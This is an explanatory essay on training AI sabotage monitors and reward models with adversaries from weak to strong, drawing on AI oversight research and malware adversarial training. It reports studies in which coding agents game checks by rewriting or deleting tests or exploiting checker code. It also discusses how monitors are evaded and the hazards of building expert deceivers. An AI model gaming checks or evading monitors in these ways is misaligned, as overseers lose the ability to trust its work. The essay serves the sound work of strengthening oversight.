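# Training AI monitors and reward models on adversaries from weak to strong

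## Overseers, adversaries and how an adversary's quality is graded

An AI overseer is a system that judges the behaviour of another AI system, called the policy. Developers use overseers to block harmful requests, to flag agents that cheat or sabotage their work, and to supply the scores used to train a model. Most overseers learn from examples of good and bad behaviour. Good examples are plentiful, but bad ones often have to come from an adversary, which is a person, program or model that produces bad outputs meant to pass as good. How skilled that adversary should be is an open question.

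Suppose a company lets AI agents write much of its code and wants a monitor to check their transcripts for sabotage. Its logs contain hardly any sabotage, so the team must create examples. A small model can cheaply plant thousands of faults in working code, though many will be crude. The company's largest model plants better faults but costs more per example. The team could also train a model to deceive, rewarding it for each fault that a reviewer misses, until its sabotage is very hard to detect. Whichever model the team picks, the monitor may soon have to judge agents more capable than any of the three.

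Natural examples of cheating can be scarce. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out research, reports that agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, and that the cheating that did occur covered only a few types. The researchers therefore inserted cheating into transcripts themselves, and their benchmark holds 128 transcripts with synthetic cheating and 41 with natural cheating. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a coding agent whose tests were locked. The agent did not cheat in 160 runs, and did so only after the prompt named the shortcut. An earlier paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), describes critics, models that write code reviews, which were trained on deliberately inserted bugs and then caught many more such bugs than human reviewers did. A team that makes its own bad examples also determines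 their quality, even if it doesn't think about it.

### How overseers learn

A classifier takes a transcript and returns a number p between 0 and 1. It learns from examples labelled 1 for bad and 0 for good. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a bad example and −log(1 − p) for a good one, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a less confident one. Jiang and colleagues had 133,009 training transcripts from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, and 26,329 of them contained an attempted shortcut such as rewriting a test so that it passes.

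A language model can also act as a classifier through its ordinary output. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) ask a model a yes-or-no question about a transcript and use the probability that it answers "1" as the suspicion score. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, then adjusts the probability of that single token. The paper distinguishes misuse classifiers, which look for harmful intent in a user, from monitors, which look for dangerous acts by the AI. Developers often fine-tune misuse classifiers, but for monitors they typically write a prompt and rely on the model's general ability to follow instructions.

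A reward model scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed dividing the training of an agent this way: the reward model learns from feedback what the user wants, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent to earn high scores. Their plan assumes that for many tasks people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it. The feedback usually consists of ranked pairs, a better answer and a worse one. The standard way to learn from such pairs, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) writes it out in full. For a prompt x and answers a and b, the reward model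 assigns scores r(x, a) and r(x, b), and the probability that a is the better answer is

P(a ≻ b | x) = exp r(x, a) / [exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b)] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training minimises the average, over all pairs of a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)).

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. At a gap of zero, the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. At a gap of 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the model instead scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. The gradient that pushes the scores apart has size 1 − σ(gap), which falls from 0.5 at a gap of zero to less than 0.01 at a gap of 5. The model therefore learns almost nothing from a rejected answer that it already scores far below the preferred one. The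 adversary's quality affects the reward model's training because it determines how good the rejected answers are.

A verifier judges whether a solution is correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They sampled correct and incorrect solutions to each problem and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to the pairs. Adding the same constant to the score of every solution to a problem leaves this loss unchanged, so they included a term that keeps the scores near zero. In early trials, cross-entropy loss worked about as well. The three kinds of overseer therefore differ less in their mathematics than in what they judge, and the same collection of bad examples could often help train any of them. Ordinary programs that check an agent's work, such as unit tests, are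 also called verifiers, but they do not learn from examples, so somebody has to patch them.

### Catches and false alarms

An overseer scores each output, and its operator picks the threshold above which an output is flagged. The catch rate is the share of bad outputs that are flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that are flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

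Suppose a monitor scores fifteen transcripts from 0 to 100. The ten good ones receive 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 35 and 70, and the five bad ones receive 9, 30, 60, 80 and 90. If the team tolerates false alarms on one in ten good transcripts, it can set the threshold at 50. The monitor then flags one good transcript and three bad ones, so its false-alarm rate is 10% and its catch rate is 60%. If the team tolerates no false alarms, it has to set the threshold above 70, and the catch rate drops to 40%.

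AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the ranking without a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad output scores higher than a random good one, counting ties as half. The fifteen transcripts form fifty pairs of one bad and one good transcript, and the bad one scores higher in 41 of them, so the AUROC is 0.82. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

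A single number like AUROC can hide how much a monitor catches at the low false-alarm rates operators need. A second monitor might rank two good transcripts highest, then all five bad ones, then the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.80, barely lower than the first monitor's, but it would catch nothing at a false-alarm rate of one in ten. Real operators work at much lower rates than that, because honest transcripts vastly outnumber bad ones. A monitor that flags 1% of 100,000 honest transcripts a day gives its reviewers a thousand false leads. For their strongest classifiers, Martin and Roger therefore report a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. Jiang and colleagues' best monitor that needed no extra pass through the language model had an AUROC of 0.997, close to two rivals' 0.990 and 0.993. But at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught 99%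 of shortcuts and the rivals caught 91–93%, so the rivals missed at least seven times as many.

Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested their panel of AI reviewers on 102 honest submissions and saw no false alarms. With so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

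### Four scales of adversary quality

A "stronger" adversary can mean at least four things, and a study that trains on adversaries "from weak to strong" may use any of these meanings.

Capability is the general ability of the model that generates the bad outputs. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured it with Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. They had language models play adversary and overseer against each other in four games and compared each model's rating in each role with its general rating. They propose that skill at such a game stays flat below some level of general ability, then rises with it, and flattens again when the game leaves no room to improve. In two of the four games, the adversary's rating barely moved with general ability. In another, the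 adversary had to hide a fault in a program. More capable models won more often, but only because more of their faults worked. Among working faults, those from more capable models were no better at getting past the overseer. The models dated from early 2025 and the faults were simple, often obvious to a person, so the finding may not hold for current systems. It does show that a more capable generator can produce more usable examples without making them subtler.

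Effort is the amount of optimisation behind an output. The same model can make one quick attempt or train for thousands of steps with a reward for fooling the overseer. Kirchner and colleagues measured how many training steps an adversary needed before its wrong solutions scored as well as correct ones, and found that larger verifiers took longer to fool. A step count is therefore not a fixed grade of an adversary's quality, since a thousand steps may be enough to fool one overseer but have no effect on another.

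Subtlety is how hard the result is for some judge to detect. Huang and colleagues allowed models to game the scoring of research tasks and collected 505 confirmed cases. Reviewers who saw only the submitted code and the reported score missed 6.5% of them. They missed 0.4% of the cases that raised the score most, so an adversary can be highly effective at its task and still be easy to catch. They missed 20% of the cases rated most novel, though few cases fell in that group. Across 14 models, a model's standing on a general benchmark was only weakly correlated with the number of its cases that reviewers missed (rank correlation 0.32), and the researchers call these data exploratory.

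How subtle an output is also depends on the judge. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that language models have much more trouble detecting cheating that depends on the meaning of the code in its context than cheating visible in its syntax. Two judges can also rank the same sets of cheats in opposite orders of difficulty. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, a simple detector built on the syntactic structure of the code reached an AUROC of 0.988 on problems where the agent could edit the tests and 0.500, which is chance, on problems where it could not. A prompted language model scored 0.672 when the agent could edit the tests and 0.995 when it could not.

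Information is what the adversary knows about the task or the check it faces. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a less capable adversary outperforming a more capable one when it has more information. The study asked models to get a passing mark on 102 command-line tasks without doing the work. Without access to the checking program's source code, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 69.9% of trials and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 23.2%. Gemini was also weaker at solving the tasks honestly, at 80.7% against 93.1%. When Gemini could read the source code, its success rate at passing without doing the work rose to 83.3%. Capability still mattered when both models had the code, as Opus then reached 99.3%. The checkers were programs rather than learned monitors, so the size of the effect may not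 carry over to learned monitors, but there is no obvious reason for its direction to differ.

The company's three sources of sabotage do not fall on a single scale. The small and large models differ in capability, while the model trained to deceive stands out for its effort and could be any size. Grading examples by subtlety comes closest to what the monitor will face, but someone has to choose a judge of subtlety, and if that judge is the monitor under training, an example's grade will change as the monitor learns. Capability is easier to state in advance but, on the evidence above, is only loosely tied to how hard the outputs are to catch.

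### Grades, labels and the other "weak-to-strong"

An example's grade measures how hard it is to catch, while its label records whether it is bad. Clumsy sabotage that fails has a low grade but a bad label, and confusing the two harms the monitors trained on it. Jiang and colleagues labelled the same transcripts in two ways, once counting every attempted shortcut as bad and once counting only shortcuts that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. On problems with editable tests, monitors trained on the narrower labels ranked attempted shortcuts with an AUROC between 0.133 and 0.650, mostly worse than chance, compared with 0.962 to 0.998 for monitors trained on the broader labels. Fewer than 3% of the attempts in that part of the training data had succeeded, so the narrower labels marked nearly all the cheating there as good behaviour. Where the tests were locked, most attempts succeeded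 and the gap was much smaller. A team that gathers examples from weak adversaries will get many failed attempts, and it has to label them bad.

A team may train on one grade of adversary and test on five, or train on four and hold out the fifth and strongest for testing. Only the second kind of test measures performance against adversaries stronger than those in training. Zeng and colleagues took this approach, using weaker models to repair their checkers and stronger ones only for testing. The 0.997 that Jiang's group reports does not measure performance against stronger adversaries. The test problems were new to the monitor, but the same Qwen3-8B wrote the transcripts for both training and testing.

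This difficulty is an example of distribution shift, in which the data an overseer sees in use differ from its training data. Leike and colleagues listed poor performance outside the training distribution among the known weaknesses of machine learning. How much an overseer's performance drops depends on the shift. Martin and Roger trained a classifier on conversations in which users sought help with cyberattacks, then tested it on transcripts of agents taking dangerous actions. It gained 75% of the improvement that training on agent transcripts would have brought. This result is encouraging for changes of subject, but it does not establish that an overseer will cope with a more skilled adversary.

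Finally, "weak-to-strong generalisation" has an established meaning that is easy to mistake for the problem of weak and strong adversaries. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model can learn from a weak model's labels. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label fresh data, mistakes included, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison they trained the larger model on correct labels as well. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

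PGR = (strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the PGR is 0.5. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" found roughly that recovery on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, but much less on reward modelling. In that experiment, a weak model supplies the labels, and some of them are wrong. In the company's case, the labels are right, because the team ordered the sabotage and knows where it is, but the producer of the bad outputs is weak. The hope is that an overseer trained on weak sabotage will recognise expert sabotage, and the PGR, whether good or bad, is not evidence about that.

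### Five positions

Researchers and developers can choose an overseer's training examples in several ways. Their choice depends largely on whether an overseer trained on weak examples learns to recognize the fault itself or only a surface sign that happens to accompany it, and on whether any overseer stays reliable against policies stronger than those it trained on.

Strongest-only training uses only examples from the best adversary the team can build, on the view that an overseer able to catch expert sabotage will also catch clumsy sabotage. A graded mixture includes examples from several skill levels, so that the overseer can learn what bad outputs have in common as they become harder to spot. A curriculum presents the same range of examples from easy to hard, in the expectation that the early ones make the later ones learnable. Retraining in rounds replaces the fixed set of examples with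 repeated training on outputs from the newest policy or the newest adversary. The last approach uses no adversary examples and relies on a capable general-purpose model with a well-written prompt.

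## The case for training only on the strongest adversary

Developers who favour strongest-only training can point to adversarial training, a common defence against inputs built to fool image classifiers. A program searches for altered versions of each training example that the classifier gets wrong, and the classifier then trains on those versions with the correct labels. Security researchers have since applied the method to detectors of harmful programs and documents, and most of the useful experiments come from that field. Like an AI overseer, a malware detector must catch bad items whose makers want them to pass as good. But these detectors are small networks that read bytes or lists of file features. They lack a language model's general knowledge, so their results are at best a rough guide to how a monitor would behave.

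### Minimising the worst case

Ordinary training chooses an overseer's parameters θ to minimise its total loss on the training examples. Adversarial training adds the loss on the worst version of each example that an adversary could make. Let P(x) be the set of versions of x open to the adversary, f(x, θ) the overseer's output, y the correct label and L the loss. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, write the objective as

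min over θ of Σ [ λ · max over x′ in P(x) of L(f(x′, θ), y) + (1 − λ) · L(f(x, θ), y) ].

The sum runs over all training examples, and λ, commonly 0.5, sets the weight of the altered examples against the unaltered ones.

Training alternates between an inner and an outer step. The inner step holds θ fixed and searches P(x) for the version with the highest loss. The outer step changes θ to reduce that loss. The search then starts again, because a different version may have the highest loss under the new θ.

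Suppose an adversary can produce four versions of one act of sabotage, and a monitor gives them suspicion scores of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Their cross-entropy losses are 0.05, 0.22, 0.51 and 1.20. The inner search returns the last version because it has the highest loss, and the outer step raises its score. If training continues until the highest of the four losses is 0.22, every version must score at least 0.8.

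The premise of strongest-only training is that whoever resists the worst case resists everything milder. For nested sets of attacks the proof takes one line. If the weak attacks W all lie inside the set of strong attacks S, then for every θ

max over W of L ≤ max over S of L,

because the highest value in a set is at least as high as the highest value in any part of it. An overseer with a low loss on the worst attack in S therefore has a low loss on everything in W, and a team gains no further protection by training on W separately. Weak examples also stop being informative early, once the overseer scores them correctly by a wide margin. If every example costs money and review time, it seems sensible to pay only for those that still fool the overseer.

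The proof requires nested sets and a search that finds the true maximum, and a more capable adversary guarantees neither. An expert saboteur could write clumsy faults but rarely will, so a collection of its sabotage contains few of them. Suppose all the expert's faults are arithmetic slips in tidy, well-tested code. A monitor trained on them might learn to look for such slips and give a low suspicion score to an agent that deletes a failing test. An exact search over all possible sabotage would find the deleted test, because the monitor's loss on it would be high. In the min-max objective, the "strongest" attack is whatever fools the current overseer most, and sometimes that is a crude one. A team that trains only on the outputs of one highly capable adversary no longer searches for that attack, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

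### A check on the premise

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) allows a fairly direct check of the case for training only on the strongest adversary. It describes neural networks trained to recognise malicious PDF files. A PDF file has a tree structure, with 42 possible main branches in their data. They considered one attacker who may add content under one branch and another who may add content under as many as 41, so the second can make every attack the first can. For a given set of attacks, they computed an upper bound on the loss over the whole set and trained the network to lower it. Because they did this instead of searching for the worst file, training covered every attack in the set.

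The network trained against the large allowance caught 99.9% of malicious files whether the attacker used the large allowance or the small one. The network trained against the small allowance caught nearly all malicious files when the attacker used the small allowance, but none when the attacker used the large one. The premise holds here, and training on the strongest attacks is clearly better.

The argument fails in the same experiments when either condition is missing. Chen and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial retraining, which uses the attacks that a search finds and has no bound on the worst case. After retraining for the large allowance, the network caught 0% of attacked files under both allowances. After retraining for the small allowance, it caught 10% of files attacked within the small allowance and 15% of those attacked within the large one. An exact worst-case test could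 not give a higher figure for the large allowance than for the small one, so the attack used for testing must also have missed some evasions.

The nesting condition matters just as much. Removing content is a different kind of change from adding it, and training against the worst additions made the network much worse at handling removals. When the attacker removed content under up to two branches, a network with no robustness training still caught 88% of the files, but the network trained on the large allowance for additions caught only 22%.

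In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) argue from earlier findings of this kind that an adversarially trained detector is biased towards the attacks in its training and can lose robustness to others. They conclude that developers should train on the full range of attacks that are feasible in practice, and possibly on no others. They applied this to a detector from a commercial antivirus product, using a defined set of permitted changes, and attack success fell from about 100% to about 0% after several rounds of attack and retraining. This supports worst-case training where a team can list everything an adversary can do, but it is hard to see how a team could write such a list for an AI agent that edits a large codebase.

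### More effort and larger budgets

Lucas and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on how strong the training attacks should be. Their detector reads the raw bytes of Windows programs, and before any hardening it caught 96% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. They used three attacks, here called A, B and C, that alter a program without changing what it does. Attacks A and B have a size budget, which limits the file's growth to 1%, 3% or 5%. They also varied the effort behind A and C by changing the maximum number of passes each attack makes over the program.

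They tested the attacks directly against the hardened detector, using 100 malicious programs it had not seen, with up to 200 passes and five repetitions. An attack succeeded if the program's score fell below the threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless programs. Against the original detector, A succeeded 90% of the time, B 84% and C 26%.

Training on optimised examples protected the detector far better than training on random ones. A still succeeded 78% of the time against a detector trained on random changes of the type that A makes, but only 13% of the time against one trained on changes optimised to fool it. Training on random changes reduced B's success from 84% to 79%, while training on optimised ones reduced it to 30%. Training on random changes gave no protection against C. The optimised versions of A and B took only 12–20% longer to make, so using random examples saved little time.

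More effort also helped within the optimised examples. For attack A, the researchers capped the training attack at four levels:

| Passes allowed in training | Seconds per example | Success of attack A in testing | Catch rate on unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 30% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 45 | 16% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 63 | 13% | 94.8% |
| 10 | 101 | 9% | 94.6% |

The extra protection came with almost no change in the catch rate on unaltered malware (at a 0.1% false-alarm rate). Increasing the attack's effort also helped more than adding training examples. With 5.5 times as many examples, the average success of A fell only from 21% to 14%, although the catch rate on unaltered malware did recover from about 90% to 95%. Raising the cap on A from one pass to ten also reduced the success of other attacks, from 79% to 55% for B and from 19% to 13% for C. But training on C with ten passes instead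 of one raised B's success from 80% to 89%.

These results favour strong training examples, but they do not show that a team needs the strongest. Training on single-pass attacks produced 60 of the 81 percentage points gained. Every detector in the table resisted most test attacks of up to 200 passes, at least twenty times the effort behind its training examples. Lucas and colleagues never trained on 200-pass attacks, so it is unknown how much further that would have lowered the attacks' success rate.

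The result was different for the size budget, where training on only the weakest grade, a 1% budget, protected a detector against budgets three to five times larger about as well as training on those budgets did. Averaged over all three test budgets, A succeeded about 20% of the time against a detector trained on A at the 1% budget alone, and 16% of the time against one trained on all three. The detector trained at 1% also caught slightly more unaltered malware, 95.5% against 95.0%.

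With B, training on the larger budgets badly weakened the detector. Training on the 1% budget cut B's success rate to about a third and lowered the catch rate on unaltered malware to 90%. Training on all three budgets lowered that catch rate to 17%, and all three attacks then succeeded 94% of the time, including C, which had succeeded only 26% of the time against the original detector. Much of this increase comes from how the researchers count success, since a detector that misses 83% of unaltered malware lets most programs through without any attack. The 5% budget seems to have weakened the detector, because one trained on only the 1% and 3% budgets still resisted B better than the original had.

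Extra effort may help because more passes aim the changes more precisely at the detector's weak points. A larger budget may not help because it allows more change, and the examples then look less like the programs the detector normally sees. Lucas and colleagues suggest this mismatch as a reason for the slightly better catch rate with small-budget versions of A, and it would also fit the collapse with B. They conclude that training on attacks that work similarly to the expected ones matters more than using the most effective version of an attack.

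For a team that makes sabotage examples, the closest equivalent of more passes is optimising each fault against the monitor, and the closest equivalent of a larger budget is letting the saboteur rewrite more of the code. If the analogy holds, the team should prioritise optimisation. However, the experiments are not a clean test of strongest-only training, because Lucas and colleagues trained no detector on the largest budget alone, and half of every training batch consisted of unaltered programs, so even their strongest mixtures included plenty of easy malware.

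Work on image classification is also inconclusive. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) describes two earlier findings that conflict. One group found that examples from a quick single-step search helped more than those from a repeated search. Another found that single-step examples could reduce robustness, while examples from a more elaborate search increased it. Some researchers avoid the choice by raising the attack's strength during training, a method known as curriculum adversarial training.

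### False alarms

An overseer can resist every attack by flagging everything, so any gain in robustness has to be weighed against false alarms. Citing earlier work, Chen and colleagues write that adversarial training raised the false-alarm rate of a PDF malware detector to as much as 85% and that of an Android malware detector to 67%. However, only the 85% figure is a false-alarm rate in the original source.

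The talk *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Evans, 2017) presented a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.00 that was then retrained twice on malicious files that had evaded it. On ordinary harmless files, the rate rose to 30% after one round and 53% after two. The talk also reports rates of 78% and 85%, but these come from a separate set, apparently the harmless files from which the attack had borrowed material. That would explain why the rates are higher on this set. The evasive files contained a lot of harmless content but were labelled malicious, so the detector probably learned to treat that content as a warning sign. For everyday use, 53% is the fairer figure, though it is also too high for a detector to be usable.

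Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, retrained an Android malware detector on 100 adversarial examples. The 67% is the share of previously detected malware that could still evade the detector afterwards, down from 73% before retraining. With 250 examples the share rose to 79%, so retraining on more strong examples made this detector easier to evade than it was with no retraining. They ran only one round of retraining and suggest that repeated rounds might do better.

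Even setting aside the 67% figure, training on a strong adversary leads to more errors. In the experiments of Lucas and colleagues, these errors are missed malware, because the false-alarm rate is held at 0.1%. In those of Chen and colleagues, 1.8% of the files flagged by the network trained on the large allowance were harmless, compared with 0.5% for the small allowance and 0.06% without robustness training.

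Defenders of worst-case training can answer that the developer chooses the size of the attack set. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained their main detector against small changes. It had a false-alarm rate of 0.56%, and it also became harder to evade for attackers who weren't limited to such changes. The false-alarm rate is far below 53%, but the best earlier PDF detectors had stayed below 0.1%. At these rates, a monitor reading 100,000 honest transcripts a day would raise 560 false alarms instead of fewer than 100.

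### The cost of full strength

The inner search takes a lot of compute because it has to run again whenever the overseer changes. Attack C at full strength took an average of 4,424 seconds per program. One pass through the training data needed 55,000 batches of four altered programs each, which Lucas and colleagues calculated would take about 31 years. To make the project feasible, they capped the passes, sped up the code and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes on thirteen servers. A training run then took between one and ten days. Because of the caps, the experiments include no full-strength training.

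Later work on malware detection found that such examples don't need to be working malware, which takes a lot of computation to produce. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on files with altered bytes that no longer ran as programs. Compared with detectors from the earlier adversarial training, these were on average 54% more robust and 7% more accurate on unaltered files, and training them took 91% less computation. The alterations still targeted the detector's weak points, so this fits the earlier finding that optimisation matters.

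Teams that train AI monitors face a similar problem. An adversary trained for thousands of steps to deceive one version of a monitor may have found weaknesses that the next version lacks, and a faithful min-max procedure would then require training the adversary again.

### Wrong labels and dangerous adversaries

The min-max objective assumes that every version in P(x) is as bad as the original. Malware researchers can check this by running the file. When they skip that check, a search for the hardest example tends to produce examples that are no longer bad. Chen and colleagues ran an unrestricted search against thirteen neural networks. It evaded them for more than 99% of malicious files when only the files' features were tested. They then turned 495 of the results back into real PDFs and ran them. On average, fewer than 6% were working malware that still evaded the network. Against a different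 type of detector, their search always succeeded by deleting the malicious code. A team that labelled all these files as bad would train its detector to flag harmless ones.

Label errors also make up a larger share of the examples that get past an overseer as the overseer improves. Suppose a team has 10,000 outputs labelled bad, of which 200 are actually harmless, and keeps only those that its monitor passes. If the monitor misses 20% of the truly bad outputs and correctly passes 99% of the harmless ones, the team keeps 1,960 bad outputs and 198 harmless ones, so 9% of the labels it keeps are wrong. If the monitor improves until it misses only 1% of the bad outputs, the team keeps 98 bad outputs and the same 198 harmless ones, so two thirds of the labels are wrong.

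A team can label some kinds of misbehaviour without relying on anyone to notice them. If it asks for a fault in a program, for example, it can also require a hidden test that fails because of the fault. But no such test exists for a misleading summary or a research decision that quietly favours the wrong conclusion, so someone has to judge those examples, and people are most likely to err on the subtle ones. Weak examples have labelling problems too, because some attempts fail, but a team can avoid most of these problems by counting every attempt as bad.

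Making expert examples also means building an expert deceiver. Someone could steal the model or repurpose it. Its transcripts show how to get past the monitor, and they could end up in the training data of a later policy. These hazards grow with the adversary's skill, so they are greatest when a team trains only on the strongest adversary. A team can reduce them by isolating the adversary, deleting it once it has produced enough examples and restricting access to the transcripts. It can also confine the adversary to a narrow task, as Kirchner and colleagues did when they trained theirs to write convincing wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Because its task was so narrow, that adversary was of little use to a criminal, but a team can also learn little from it about how an expert might sabotage a large codebase, which is what the team would most want to know.

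## The case for training on a mixture from weak to strong

A graded mixture keeps some expert examples but spends the rest of the budget on weaker adversaries. The company that wants a sabotage monitor could use many crude faults from its small model, fewer from its largest model, and fewer still from the model trained to deceive. This would save money and reduce the need for a dangerous adversary. Supporters of mixtures also argue that the weaker examples make the monitor better.

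### The mixture objective

Suppose a team has bad outputs from G grades of adversary, numbered from weakest to strongest. Let L_g(θ) be the overseer's average loss on bad outputs of grade g, and L₀(θ) its average loss on good outputs. Training on a mixture solves

min over θ of w₀ · L₀(θ) + w₁ · L₁(θ) + … + w_G · L_G(θ),

where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Strongest-only training sets every adversary weight except w_G to zero.

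The weights determine how training trades some mistakes against others. If a single θ gives a low loss on every grade, training with almost any positive weights will lead to it. The weights matter when the overseer can't do well on everything at once, because it is too small, it has too little data, or the grades require conflicting rules. A worst-case objective over grades would instead put all the adversary weight on whichever grade currently has the highest loss.

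Pooling all the examples without setting weights still weights each grade by its size. With 9,000 crude examples and 1,000 expert ones, the crude grade gets nine times the weight, but its influence shrinks as the monitor learns to catch crude sabotage. Under cross-entropy loss, a bad example with suspicion score p produces a gradient of magnitude 1 − p on the monitor's log-odds. If the monitor scores crude sabotage at 0.99 and expert sabotage at 0.3, then multiplying each gradient by the grade's share of the pool gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the crude examples and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for the expert ones, nearly eight times as much. Easy examples that the monitor has mastered therefore do little harm beyond using computation. A high weight on the expert grade can't make up for a lack of variety, because a monitor that repeatedly sees the same small set of expert examples may memorise them.

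Many developers do not deliberately set the proportions of the mixture. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier for specialised domains and grades the difficulty of its data by how many of four existing classifiers fail on each item. At least three failed on 7.6% of the training prompts, compared with 14.4% of the test prompts. The process that generated the data had no way to set the difficulty.

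A team that wants to train on a mixture needs a source of examples at each level of strength. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge AI agents, uses three kinds of bad transcripts: natural mistakes by a range of models, transcripts with faults inserted by rule, such as a dropped constraint or a wrong budget figure, and near misses made by slightly editing a transcript that had scored highly. Asking a model to insert errors is easy but tends to produce only weak examples. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples from mathematics in which the inserted errors, such as mixing up two variables, were much simpler than those that occur in real problem-solving.

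### Coverage

A team rarely knows how skilfully the next agent will misbehave. The company may replace its agent within months, and a single agent may sabotage one task clumsily and another expertly. Advocates of a mixture therefore want to train the monitor on the whole range of skill it might face. This assumes that training on one skill level leaves a monitor worse at catching sabotage at the others. If a monitor trained only on expert sabotage also caught crude sabotage, adding the weaker examples would not help.

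Suppose a monitor trained only on expert sabotage catches 90% of expert attempts and 70% of crude ones, while one trained on a mixture catches 85% and 95% at the same false-alarm rate. The expert-trained monitor catches more attempts only if more than five in six are expert. But if missing one expert attempt does as much damage as missing ten crude ones, the expert-trained monitor is better if more than a third of attempts are expert. A policy that has learned which kind of sabotage the monitor misses most could use only that kind, though. The mixture-trained monitor is better against such a policy because its lowest catch rate is 85% instead of 70%.

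Some evidence for coverage comes from *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), which trained a reward model to predict whether a coding agent had fixed a software problem. Shum and colleagues compared training on attempts by the agent under test, on attempts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and on both. With Qwen3-Coder-Flash as the agent, the AUROC was 0.785 with its own attempts, 0.778 with Claude's and 0.804 with the mixture. With the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max, the figures were 0.727, 0.728 and 0.751. The mixture was slightly worse at picking the best of 32 attempts by Max (70.2% solved, against 71.0% with Max's own attempts). Shum and colleagues don't state whether the three training sets were the same size, and the agents weren't failing deliberately. The result supports using several sources, but it is little evidence about using several levels of deception.

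### Learnability

Clear cases of sabotage may help an overseer learn what to look for. An expert's sabotage can differ from honest work in one line out of thousands, so a small set of such examples leaves many explanations for why they are bad. Examples with a deleted test or a disabled safety check leave fewer explanations. This assumes the overseer doesn't already have the concept of sabotage and can't easily learn it from the hardest examples.

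Work on image classifiers gives this some support. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that adversarial training makes already hard examples much harder, while easy ones change less. As the allowed alterations to the images grew, the network increasingly memorised the hard examples and performed worse on new images. A monitor could likewise fit every expert example in its training set without learning anything that applies to new ones.

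Studies of language models suggest that harder examples can teach more than easy ones. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that models learned far more from plausible wrong answers than from other wrong answers, and that the plausible ones made them better at telling correct answers from plausible errors. A modern language model's pretraining data already includes a great deal about sabotage and fraud, so the model probably doesn't need thousands of obvious cases to learn what they are. The argument that easy examples help an overseer learn is therefore stronger when the overseer is small or trained from scratch.

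### Retention

Training on expert sabotage alone could make a monitor worse at catching crude sabotage. A pretrained model that can already recognise a deleted test may lose some of that ability as it learns to look for subtle faults, and a monitor trained from scratch might never learn to recognise one. Mixing in crude examples guards against both problems. These examples have almost no effect on training while the monitor scores them correctly, but if its scores become less accurate, their loss rises and training corrects the monitor. A small share of crude examples may therefore be enough.

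*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) provides weak evidence that the danger is real for safety classifiers built on language models. A trained classifier judged each training prompt four times and was right every time on 85% of them. The researchers treated the rest as difficult. In one experiment, they added extra copies of the difficult prompts to the full training set and trained the classifier again, which kept the mixture but gave the hard cases more weight. In another, they applied reinforcement learning to the difficult prompts, which improved the detection of harmful content on some tasks but lowered the overall score. The choice of prompts, reinforcement learning itself or both may have caused the drop.

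### Ranked examples and the direction of improvement

Graded examples can also carry information that labels of good or bad leave out. A reward model trained on answers graded from poor to very poor can learn what changes between the grades and extend the pattern to answers better than any in its training data. This assumes that the grades track the quality the reward model should learn.

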